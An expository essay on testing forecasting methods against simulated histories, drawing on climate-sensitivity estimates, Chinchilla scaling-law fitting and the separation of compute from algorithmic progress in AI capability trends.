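Researchers can estimate climate sensitivity from the planet's heat budget. Greenhouse gases and other influences change the flow of heat by an amount F, called the forcing. As the planet warms by T, it sends more heat back to space, and the remainder, N, accumulates mostly in the oceans. The extra heat lost per degree of warming is therefore (F − N)/T. If doubling CO2 produces a forcing of F₂, the sensitivity is

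F₂ × T / (F − N).

One widely used set of estimates compares 1970–2009 with 1860–1879. It puts warming at 0.48°C, the change in forcing at 1.21 watts per square metre, the change in heat uptake at 0.35 and the forcing from doubled CO₂ at 3.44. These values give a climate sensitivity of 3.44 × 0.48 / (1.21 − 0.35), or about 1.9°C.

In a climate model, researchers can compare an estimate of climate sensitivity from the simulated historical record with the model's known response to CO2. Gregory, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *How accurately can the climate sensitivity to CO2 be estimated from historical climate change?*, made this comparison and found that natural variability makes the estimate uncertain and can bias it about 10% too high. Dessler (2020), in *Potential Problems Measuring Climate Sensitivity from the Historical Record*, treats the real record as one of many that could have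 occurred. In the model Dessler analysed, natural variability alone caused estimates to range from 0.3°C below their average to 0.5°C above it.

A larger problem is that the heat lost per degree depends on where the warming happens, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. In recent decades, the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have cooled while the world has warmed. Cool water under warmer air favours low cloud, which reflects sunlight. Warming in the western Pacific heats the upper air efficiently, which helps the planet shed heat. Both effects make the climate look less sensitive than it would if the cool regions eventually warmed, as climate models predict.

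In *Accounting for Changing Temperature Patterns Increases Historical Estimates of Climate Sensitivity* (2018), Andrews, Gregory and colleagues measured the effect by giving eight atmosphere models the observed sea temperatures and sea ice from 1871 to 2010. They held greenhouse gases and other forcings constant, so any change in the heat flow was a response to the observed warming. For six of the models, they could compare the resulting sensitivity with the sensitivity of the full ocean-and-atmosphere version when CO2 quadrupled.

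| Atmosphere model | Sensitivity under the historical pattern (°C) | Long-run sensitivity to CO2 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| ECHAM6.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| GFDL-AM2.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GFDL-AM3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| HadAM3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| HadGEM2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The sensitivity estimated from the historical record was too low in every model. In four of them, the estimate was between 2.13 and 2.17°C, although their long-run sensitivities ranged from 3.0 to 4.6°C. A forecaster relying on this estimate would give nearly the same answer for all four models, and more precise historical measurements would not help.

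On average, the long-run value was 67% higher than the historical one. Kyle Armour had earlier estimated the gap at 26%, using simulations in which CO2 rose steadily by 1% a year. Those simulations did not produce the observed cooling in the Pacific and Southern Ocean, so they missed much of the bias. Perfect-model tests can also miss much of an estimator's bias whenever the simulated history lacks a feature of the real one that affects the estimator.

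The bias was also largest in the decades since about 1980. Those decades were the least representative of the long run, even though satellite observations of the heat budget make them the best-measured part of the record.

Andrews and colleagues used these results to correct the estimate of 1.9°C, which had a 5–95% range of 0.9 to 5.0°C. Scaling the heat lost per degree by the ratio found in the models raised the estimate to 3.2°C, with a range of 1.5 to 8.1°C. Adding the difference found in the models instead gave 2.7°C, with a range of 1.1 to 10.2°C. With ranges this wide, a final estimate depends heavily on other evidence or on the prior.

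The correction assumes that the models are right about future warming patterns, which nobody has yet observed. Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry argue that the pattern effect is smaller. Andrews and colleagues reply that it could be negligible only if the planet's heat loss did not depend on the pattern of warming, or if the observed pattern were already the final one, and that both conditions conflict with basic physics. This is a good argument that the effect exists, but a weaker one about its size, on which the two corrections differ by 0.5°C.

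Compute-based AI forecasts rely on a similar assumption when they extend past gains per tenfold increase in training compute into the future. Those gains may have been steady because developers used the extra compute in similar ways, and they could change if developers start using it differently. A recovery test can't reveal this risk if its simulated histories keep the gain per tenfold increase constant.

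### Scoring inputs and response separately

A forecast can fail because its inputs were wrong or because its model responded wrongly to them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated these errors in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Each projection combined an assumed path for greenhouse gases, and sometimes other influences, with a model of how temperature responds to them.

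They first compared projected and observed warming over time, and found 10 of the 17 projections consistent with the observations. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of CO2:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing).

The comparison used each projection's assumed forcing and, for the real world, 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

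The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the NASA climatologist James Hansen and colleagues. The scenario they thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. After correcting for this (1.54 ÷ 1.27), the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. So part of the 54% error that critics cited as evidence against the model's physics came from a wrong guess about emissions.

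Separating the errors can also show that a projection was accurate by luck. A 1970 projection by Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for its response to forcing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Like several projections of the time, it left out the delay caused by the oceans absorbing heat, which made the response too strong. It also left out every forcing except CO2, which made the total forcing too low, and the two errors largely cancelled. Across all the projections, the average score was 0.69 on both measures, so separating the errors explained individual results but did not raise the average score.

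The ratio becomes unreliable when the assumed inputs differ greatly from the real ones. Hansen used the same model for all three of his scenarios, but only the low-emissions one failed the response test. Its forcing was roughly constant after 2000, and oceans take time to respond, so temperature and forcing no longer rose in proportion. Hausfather and colleagues treat this as a limitation of their measure.

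A tester can score a compute-based AI forecast in the same two parts. The first part compares the projected training compute with the actual amount. The second puts the actual amount into the forecast's formula and compares the predicted capability with the measured one. A forecast that missed only because compute growth slowed would fail the first comparison and pass the second. Few compute figures are published, which limits this check on real history, but in a synthetic history the tester knows both compute and capability exactly.

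### What AI forecasting lacks and what it can copy

Physical laws limit what a plausible climate simulation can do. ClimateBench scores a model only after it passes tests of physical credibility. For example, its energy and water budgets must balance to within set tolerances, and when CO2 is quadrupled, the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the world on average. Watson-Parris and colleagues call adherence to physical laws their main substitute for checking forecasts that nobody can verify yet. AI forecasters have no equivalent, because scaling laws are patterns fitted to data and no conservation law links compute to ability. Testers therefore have less reason to reject an odd synthetic history and need to try a wider range of them.

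Climate scientists also have many simulators. Watson-Parris and colleagues could run at least some of their credibility tests on 60 existing climate models. Those models share some ideas, so they are not fully independent, but their results differ enough to be useful. Von Storch's altered method looked clearly worse than the original in one climate model and slightly better in another. For AI, the person testing a method often has to write the simulator too, and may give it the same assumptions as the method. To avoid this, someone else could write the simulator, or the tester could generate histories with one published AI timelines model and forecast them with a different one, which would be a full perfect-model test.

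Climate science has a much longer record to test against than AI forecasting does. Climate scientists have more than 150 years of widespread thermometer readings, and ClimateBench also tests models on the climates of 6,000, 21,000 and 127,000 years ago. METR's main estimate of the growth in AI time horizons covers six years. Climate scientists can also score projections made half a century ago, because the warming since then is large enough to stand out from natural variability.

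Degrading the data realistically requires no physics. A synthetic AI history should omit compute figures wherever a real developer would have withheld them, and include benchmark scores only from when someone would have created the benchmark. Smerdon criticises most pseudoproxy experiments for keeping the number of proxies constant, even though real proxies become scarcer further back in time. A simulated AI record with the same number of measurements every year would similarly make forecasting too easy.

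AI forecasters can also adopt ClimateBench's practice of setting aside a test period in advance. It reserves all observations since 2015 for testing, so developers may not train machine-learning models on them. The test period still needs correct inputs. The current simulations omit a 2020 cut in the sulphur content of ship fuel and a 2022 volcanic eruption, and Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that the scoring could count the effects of these events as model error.

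They also do not rank models by a single global number, such as the average warming since 2015, because a better model will sometimes score worse by luck. They use that number only to flag models whose range of simulated outcomes is inconsistent with what happened. Similarly, one year's best benchmark score can count against an AI forecast that gave it almost no chance, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two forecasts that both allowed for it.

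## Recovering scaling laws from simulated training runs

Researchers have already run recovery tests on scaling laws, using simulated losses in place of real training runs.

### The Chinchilla formula

Most of these tests use a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models to learn how large a model should be for a given compute budget, then used the answer to build a model called Chinchilla. The formula for loss is

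L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights (also called parameters) in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it is trained on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. A and B set the scale of the losses due to limited size and limited data, while α and β set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow.

Training uses about C ≈ 6ND FLOP, so at a fixed budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. At the best split, a slightly larger model with correspondingly fewer tokens no longer changes the loss. Solving for that point gives

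N* ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and

D* ∝ C^b, where b = α/(α + β).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and a compute budget 100 times larger is best spent on a model ten times larger trained on ten times as many tokens. With the published values of α and β, 0.34 and 0.28, b is about 0.55, so data should grow slightly faster than model size. The exponent gives only the growth rate, so to predict a token count, a forecaster also needs the intercept of the line that relates log D* to log C.

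Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their data in three ways, two of which matter here. In Approach 2, the researcher picks several compute budgets and trains models of different sizes at each one. For each budget, the researcher plots loss against the logarithm of model size, fits a parabola to the resulting U-shaped curve, and takes its lowest point as the best size. The researcher then draws a straight line through the best sizes on a log-log plot of size against compute. In Approach 3, the researcher searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit all the runs at once.

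The parabola method is popular because it is simple and considered stable. Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used it. But it estimates only how to split the compute, whereas the direct fit gives the whole formula, which a forecaster can use to predict the loss of any larger model.

### Parabolas on perfect data

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on simulated runs. The first test used ideal conditions: no noise, five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, and 15 model sizes per budget, centred exactly on the best one. The loss surface was symmetric, with α and β both 0.31. The parabola method recovered the exponent and the intercept essentially exactly.

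The next simulations changed the exponents and kept everything else ideal. One surface used the published Chinchilla values. The other was more lopsided, with α three times β, a ratio towards the upper end of what researchers have reported.

| Loss surface | True b | Estimated b | Error in intercept (log10) | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | Correct |
| Chinchilla | 0.548 | 0.548 | −0.0227 | 5% too few |
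| Lopsided | 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.114 | 23% too few |

The intercept is a base-10 logarithm, so an error of −0.114 multiplies every predicted token count by 10^(−0.114), or 0.77. Czech and colleagues also state the errors as percentages of the intercept, 4.1% and 8.5%, which makes the error in the lopsided case look much smaller than it is.

The shape of the curves explains why the exponent survives. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for its budget. The formula then gives, for any fixed budget,

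L − E = K × (e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β),

where K depends on the budget but not on w. If α equals β, the curve is symmetric and the parabola's lowest point is in the right place. If α is larger, loss rises faster on the side of the small models, and the best-fitting parabola has its lowest point at too large a model, which leaves too few tokens. A different budget changes only K, which stretches the curve vertically, so the horizontal error is the same at every budget. It therefore leaves the slope of the final line alone and goes entirely into the intercept. A tester who checked only the exponents would have given the method full marks.

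The error also grows with the range of model sizes. With models from half to twice the best size, the predicted token count was 0.3% too low on the Chinchilla surface and 1.7% too low on the lopsided one. The errors in the table come from models between one sixteenth and 16 times the best size. Real studies usually fall between these two ranges, extending to four to eight times above and below the best size. For those, the formula above implies errors of about 1% to 3% on the Chinchilla surface and 6% to 14% on the lopsided one.

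These errors waste less compute than their size suggests, because loss changes slowly near the best split. For small errors, the wasted share of the budget is roughly

(α + β)/2 × (ln r)²,

where r is the predicted token count divided by the best one. On these surfaces, 5% too few tokens wastes less than 0.1% of the compute, and 23% too few wastes about 2%.

### Sampling around the wrong point

Researchers running a real experiment don't know the best size in advance, so the range of sizes they test is rarely centred on it. Czech and colleagues imitated this on the symmetric surface by centring each budget's runs on three times the best token count. The method still recovered the exponent but predicted too many tokens. Narrow ranges gave the worst results because few of their points lay near the true minimum. Widening the range to guard against this increases the error caused by an asymmetric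 surface.

A centring error that changes with the budget harms forecasts more than a constant one. When the centre was correct at the smallest budget but drifted to three times the best token count at the largest, the exponent was also wrong, and the error grew with the distance of the extrapolation. On the lopsided surface, misplaced centres produced errors of up to 35% at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times the largest simulated budget.

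Czech and colleagues see signs of both problems in curves published by DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. They can't measure the resulting errors, because the real misplacements don't follow the simulation's neat patterns.

### Adding noise

The next experiment combined the lopsided surface and the drifting centre with random noise in the losses. It varied the noise level, the number of budgets (two to four) and the number of runs per budget (four to 32), with 256 repetitions of each combination. Each method was tested on 9,216 synthetic data sets. The table shows each method's worst error in the size exponent a, whose true value was 0.25.

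| Method | Worst error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296% |
| Direct fit from a grid of starting points, on raw losses | 74% |
| Direct fit as Hoffmann and colleagues specified it | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

Czech and colleagues emphasise the worst case because a laboratory usually runs such a study only once. That is a fair reason to report the 716%, but it is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2, while they found typical values of 0.01 to 0.05 in real experiments. Some of the designs also had only eight runs in total.

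A further experiment is stronger evidence against the parabola method because the conditions favoured that method. The surface was symmetric, the runs were centred correctly and the noise was realistic, so none of the methods was biased. The parabola method's exponent still had about eight times the variance of the direct fit's, so its typical error was nearly three times as large. The method seems not to deserve its reputation for getting more out of limited data.

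Variable projection, the best performer in the table, does the direct fit more reliably. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly, and the program only has to search over α and β. In a search over all five parameters, changing A or B barely affects the quality of the fit compared with changing α or β, and many optimisers stop before A and B have converged. The ratio between the steepest and flattest directions was about 3.5 × 10^11 in one example, and variable projection reduced it to about 11. On noise-free data, it recovered all five parameters almost perfectly.

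Testing the direct fit this way is an inverse crime, though, because Czech and colleagues generated the losses from the Chinchilla formula, the same one that the direct fit uses. The parabola method had no such advantage. The tests still show that parabolas are biased even if the Chinchilla formula is true, which is enough reason to prefer the direct fit. Czech and colleagues list the assumption that the formula is correct among their limitations.

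### The gap on Llama 3

Meta used the parabola method to plan Llama 3 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off a published chart and refitted them. Their parabolas reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537 and gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute, because a budget 6.5% smaller could reach the same loss with the best split between model size and training tokens. They estimate the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

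They also simulated the Llama 3 case by generating runs from the surface they had fitted and adding the threefold drift. This time the waste was only 0.2%, or $39,000.

The 0.2% is an error measured against a known true value, while the 6.5% is a difference between two estimates, with the direct fit used in place of a true value that nobody knows. The simulation shows that a nearly symmetric surface and a regular drift can't account for the 6.5% difference, so something else in the real data must be contributing to it.

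Flaws in the real experiment are the most likely cause of the disagreement between the two methods. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre runs and budgets whose curves barely bent, nearly all of the disagreement disappeared. But the same cleaning of DeepMind's Chinchilla data only reduced the waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. The real loss surface may also not fit the formula, in which case both methods could be wrong even if they agree after cleaning.

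A better simulation would copy the actual design, as Farmer and Lafond did when they gave each artificial cost series the length and volatility of a real one. The tester would generate losses at the model sizes and token counts in Meta's chart, add realistic noise, and apply both methods. If the methods then disagreed by about 6.5%, the design alone would explain the gap. If they agreed, the formula or unusual runs would be the more likely cause.

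The waste also depends on the surface. It was 8.0% and 10.1% in simulations based on two published models that handle audio or images as well as text, where α and β are further apart.

### Confidence intervals that needed 600,000 runs

The direct fit has also failed, in the original Chinchilla paper. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent a. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of their training runs from the positions and colours of dots on a chart and repeated the fit. The new estimate was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so its 80% interval is about 50 times wider than the published one.

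Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing an interval by a factor of 50 takes 2,500 times as many runs. That would be 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

One of the paper's lead authors later explained that the program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the optimiser stopped too early. The same thing happened on each of the resampled data sets used to calculate the interval. The interval was narrow because the estimates hardly moved from their starting values.

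A recovery test would have shown before publication that the interval was too narrow. Even with estimates as good as those in the refit, an interval 0.001 wide would have contained the true exponent in only about 2% of synthetic data sets.

The mistake affected the recommended number of tokens per weight as well as the interval. The original direct fit implied about 70 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 per weight, which is consistent with the refit. Rounding the published β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also makes the data term about 13% too large at 10^11 tokens.

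The refit also changes the error that Czech and colleagues' results imply for Chinchilla. Its exponents are nearly equal, with α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. With those values, the parabola method's token count would be less than 2% too high even for the widest range of sizes, instead of 5% too low. But Czech and colleagues' own direct fit to 217 of the smaller runs gives a β of 0.46. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.02 for β, so the choice of runs and error measure seems to matter more than noise.

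### Runs that cannot separate size from data

Many laboratories fit scaling laws to models that all have the same ratio of tokens to weights, often 20. If that ratio is k, then D = kN, and when α and β are equal the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The data now determine only the sum in brackets. Suppose E is 1.69, both exponents are 0.31 and k is 20. Setting A and B both to 400 gives the same loss at every model size as setting A to 479 and B to 200, so no number of runs at 20 tokens per weight could show which pair is right. For a model with a billion weights, both pairs give a loss of 2.60. If the developer trains that model on 200 tokens per weight instead, the first pair gives 2.46 and the second 2.53.

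In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem remains when the exponents are close but not equal, and worsens rapidly as they converge. They then trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, to compare two kinds of design. One used 12 fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, between 1 and 5. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, so the ratio varied freely.

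The fixed-ratio fits matched their own training runs better, but the crossed fits predicted new models better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On one set of texts, the fixed-ratio runs implied that the best model size grows with compute (C) as C^0.36, and the crossed runs implied C^0.68. If compute increases a hundredfold, the best model becomes 5 times larger under the fixed-ratio estimate and 23 times larger under the crossed estimate.

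The 97.3% figure somewhat overstates the evidence for the crossed design, because the 1,500 comparisons reuse the same trained models with different optimiser starting points and are far from independent. The crossed design's advantage was also smaller, at 72%, on held-out models with ratios close to those in the fixed-ratio design. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections, which include much larger models, the crossed design did better only half the time. The mathematical argument about a single ratio still holds, but it is still unclear how much using only a handful of ratios reduces accuracy in practice at large scale.

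Kricheli and colleagues used real training runs, whose true parameters are unknown, so they could score predictions but not parameter recovery. A simulation would make it possible to score both, and a laboratory could run one with almost no compute before committing to a design. Kricheli and colleagues estimate that 13 of 24 published designs leave the coefficients A and B poorly determined, though the original Chinchilla design passes their check.

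### Deliberately wrong inputs

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, kept the real Chinchilla losses but altered the model sizes. They had noticed that the sizes given in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. Refitting with either set of sizes gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. They then distorted the sizes much further, in four ways, to see what would change the result.

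Multiplying every size by the same number did little harm, because the fitted value of A absorbs the error. The exponents do not change, and the best ratio takes a different value but remains constant as compute grows. Random errors mainly widened the intervals.

Adding a constant distorted the results more, because it affects small models most. An extra 40 million weights nearly doubles the smallest model and adds about 0.25% to the largest. Across the constants tested, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. Errors that stretched or compressed the whole range of sizes had a similar effect.

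Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla's prescriptions, which seems right for errors of the size they found in the Chinchilla paper. They examined mistakes in the inputs, but did not test whether the formula holds at larger scales.

The same distinction applies to forecasters who estimate the training compute of closed models from outside. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the fitted trend still has the right slope, but if the estimates get worse as models grow, the slope will be wrong. Anything calculated from that slope will then be wrong too, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

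### A law that bends beyond the data

The Chinchilla formula assumes that the same exponents hold at every scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula in which the slope can change. With one such change, or break, it is

L = E + B × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf).

Here x is whatever the researcher scales up, such as compute or data. The break happens around x = d, g is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the break is. Compared with four simpler ones on real data, this formula gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks.

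Caballero and colleagues also tested whether the formula can predict a break before it happens. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples, and the formula extrapolated the curve correctly only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

Noise in the runs might have been the cause, so they generated noise-free data from the fitted curve and tried again. The fit still needed points at 415 or beyond. Even with the right formula and perfect data, the method could not predict the break from points well before it. More training runs would narrow the gap between 415 and 720 but could not lower the limit much below the break.

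A sharp break affects the whole scaling curve, but noise of even 0.1% would hide it until the training runs had almost reached it. For example, a break with f = 0.05 and g = 1 lowers the reducible part of the loss by about five parts in 100 million at half the scale of the break, by 0.6% at 90% of that scale, and by 3.4% at the break. A gradual break is detectable earlier.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to several variables at once, such as model size and training steps. They repeated the noise-free simulation on a puzzle in which a network must learn which four of 40 input bits determine the answer. Again, extrapolation past each break succeeded only when the fitted runs lay close to that break.

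An interval from a scaling-law fit assumes that no sharp break lies between the largest run and the forecast. A tester can include such breaks in some of the synthetic histories and measure how much coverage falls. If one history in ten has a break large enough to push the result outside the interval, coverage that would otherwise be 95% will drop to about 86%. The forecaster can't use the data before the break to check whether one in ten is the right proportion, and needs other evidence, such as how often earlier scaling curves have bent. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes a related criticism of methods that return only a single best curve, since the extrapolation is uncertain even with flexible formulas.

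### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Breaks are a greater concern for abilities than for loss. Caballero and colleagues note that loss on text similar to the training data usually follows a power law, while performance on particular tasks is often harder to predict and sometimes gets worse before it gets better.

In their 2026 work, they extrapolated both loss and test performance for the same three sets of language models, so the errors can be compared directly. The typical error was 0.4% to 0.8% for loss and 1.1% to 2.2% for tests of common sense and of predicting a passage's last word. The percentages for loss can make the forecasts look too accurate, though, because most of a model's loss may be a floor that no amount of training can remove. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.8, a 0.5% error in the loss is 0.01, which is 5% of the 0.2 that training could still remove.

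Task scores also vary more between otherwise identical training runs. In the 2022 paper, Caballero and colleagues predicted the largest GPT-3 model's scores on some tasks from seven smaller versions. They report that on many other tasks this variation was so large that an accurate forecast would need considerably more than seven data points.

Forecasting abilities from a scaling law takes two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to ability. Every recovery test by Czech and colleagues covers only the first. To test the second, the simulator needs a separate rule linking loss to task scores, with its own noise and possible breaks. The tester should then score the two steps separately, like the inputs and response of a climate projection.

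## Separating compute from algorithmic progress in a simulated history

AI systems have improved partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they get more out of each unit of it. Both changes have gone on for years at a fairly steady pace. Forecasters need to know how much each contributed to predict what would happen if compute growth slowed, but not to extend the trend in capability. A simulated history shows how little they can learn about these contributions from the usual data.

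### A world with two causes

The rule for this world comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

C = k × ln(F) + b × t.

C is capability on that paper's scale, F is training compute and t is time in years. The parameter k is the gain from more compute with the algorithms held fixed, and b is the yearly gain from better algorithms with compute held fixed. "Better algorithms" here includes better training data, because the fit can't separate the two. The paper's central estimates are k = 0.168 and b = 0.297 a year.

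Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.50, so compute adds about 0.25 units a year. Algorithms add another 0.30, for a total of 0.55, the rate the paper found at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models is growing slightly faster, at 5-fold a year. That would raise the total to 0.57, well within the paper's interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The example keeps 4.5 because that figure reproduces the measured trend.

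Researchers usually state algorithmic progress as an efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In this world it is

e^(b/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9.

If compute grew by exactly 4.5 times every year, no amount of data would be enough to recover k and b. A world with k = 0.10 and b = 0.40 would produce the same scores on the same dates, and so would one with k = 0.30 and b = 0.10, even though efficiency grows 54-fold a year in the first and 1.4-fold in the second.

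Real developers don't follow the compute trend exactly, and only their departures from it help separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress. If a model trained on three times the usual compute for its date also scores higher than usual, the difference in score is evidence about k. When the departures are small, noise hides their effect on scores.

The size of the problem depends on the correlation r between log compute and time. Compared with uncorrelated data, the standard errors of k and b are larger by a factor of

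1/√(1 − r²),

which is 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. To make up for this with more data, a forecaster would need about 10 times as many models in the first case and 50 times as many in the second.

The table applies this to 24 frontier models released one per quarter, with an independent error of 0.15 in each score.

| Correlation | Typical departure from compute trend | Standard error of total growth | Standard error of b | Standard error of k |
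|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Factor of 2.4 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | Factor of 1.4 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

Estimates of total growth are equally precise in both rows, and about 95% of them would fall between 0.51 and 0.58. For b, the same range runs from 0.19 to 0.41 at a correlation of 0.95, and from 0.05 to 0.54 at 0.99. At 0.99, the forecaster knows total growth to within a few percent but can hardly tell whether algorithms contributed a tenth of it or nearly all of it.

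### Why the efficiency gain is so uncertain

Converting b into an efficiency gain makes things worse. Let s be total growth and G the yearly growth factor of compute. Since b is whatever part of s compute doesn't explain, the efficiency gain is

e^(s/k) / G.

The data determine s and G well, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. At a correlation of 0.95, 95% of the estimates of k lie between about 0.10 and 0.24. The low end implies an efficiency gain of 61-fold a year, and the high end implies 2.2-fold. A low k raises the estimated gain in two ways, by attributing more of the growth to algorithms and by making each unit of that growth equivalent to more compute.

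*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids the correlation by estimating k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. It had enough data for three families, each with four Meta models.

| Model family | Estimated k | Published yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) | Gain from the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 4.7× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 3.5× |
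| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 22× |

The last column uses the same total growth and the same compute growth for every family, and its values are close to the published figures. So the gap between 4-fold and 20-fold comes almost entirely from different values of k. The paper questions the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but reports no good reason to exclude it.

The paper also estimated k from all the models with known compute, without separating them into families, and got 0.22, with an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year at the capability frontier. The larger sample makes k look more precise, but the paper warns that this method overestimates it, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. In the simulated world, with a correlation of 0.95, regressing capability on log compute alone gives an average k of about 0.35. At that value, compute accounts for nearly all the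 growth, and the apparent efficiency gain falls from 5.9-fold to about 1.1-fold. The error is probably much smaller in the real data because that sample includes many models that were far from the frontier when they came out.

### When compute growth slows

If the growth of log compute halves, compute grows 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Compute then adds 0.126 units a year and algorithms still add 0.297, so true growth falls to 0.42.

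A forecaster who fitted capability against the date alone will still predict a gain of 0.55 units a year, while one who credited all past growth to compute will predict 0.275. Over three years, the forecasts total 1.65 and 0.82 units, and the true gain is 1.27. Before the slowdown, both methods would have fitted the record well and passed a backtest.

Fitting both causes removes the bias but leaves the forecast uncertain. With the 24 models above, 95% of the predicted growth rates would lie between 0.36 and 0.49 at a correlation of 0.95. At 0.99 they would lie between 0.30 and 0.55, a range as wide as most of the gap between the two one-cause forecasts. If compute had kept growing at the old pace, the same fits would have predicted growth to within about 0.035 at either correlation. A recovery test that scores only forecasts of an unbroken trend would therefore not reveal this uncertainty.

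### Hidden differences between developers

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to separate compute from algorithmic progress in language models. It modified the Chinchilla formula so that the effective size of the model and of its training data grew exponentially with the date. The fit to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 implied that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3).

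Ho and colleagues list this correlation as a limitation, because developers scaled up compute and improved their algorithms at the same time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later described a similar problem with dividing the estimated efficiency gain into its parts. Small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from more efficient use of data to more efficient use of model size, while the estimate of the overall gain stayed much more stable.

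The model also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, used a Monte Carlo experiment to test what happens if they don't. Whitfill kept the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample and simulated losses, giving each developer a hidden advantage or disadvantage in data efficiency. The simulation left out model size for simplicity. True algorithmic progress was 45% a year, and each setting had 1,000 simulated histories.

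The result depended on whether developers with better algorithms used more data or less. The fit estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and at 93% a year when it was −0.5. Either sign is plausible. The best-funded developers may have both the best algorithms and the most data, but a developer with better algorithms can also match its competitors with less data.

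Whitfill's formula for the bias shows why the correlation with time matters here too. Let a be the true yearly progress and g the yearly growth of the input, both in logarithms. Let V be the variance of the log input that the date doesn't explain, and c its covariance with hidden quality. In a large sample, the fit returns

(a + g) × V/(V + c) − g.

If the input follows its trend closely, V is small, and even a small covariance heavily biases the estimate. For example, suppose that developers in the two-cause world differ in hidden efficiency by a typical factor of 1.65, and that their hidden efficiency has a correlation of 0.5 with their departures from the compute trend. With log compute and time correlated at 0.95, the estimated efficiency gain would be 2.8-fold instead of 5.9-fold. If the correlation with hidden efficiency were −0.5, the estimate would be 23-fold. Adding more models to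 the data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

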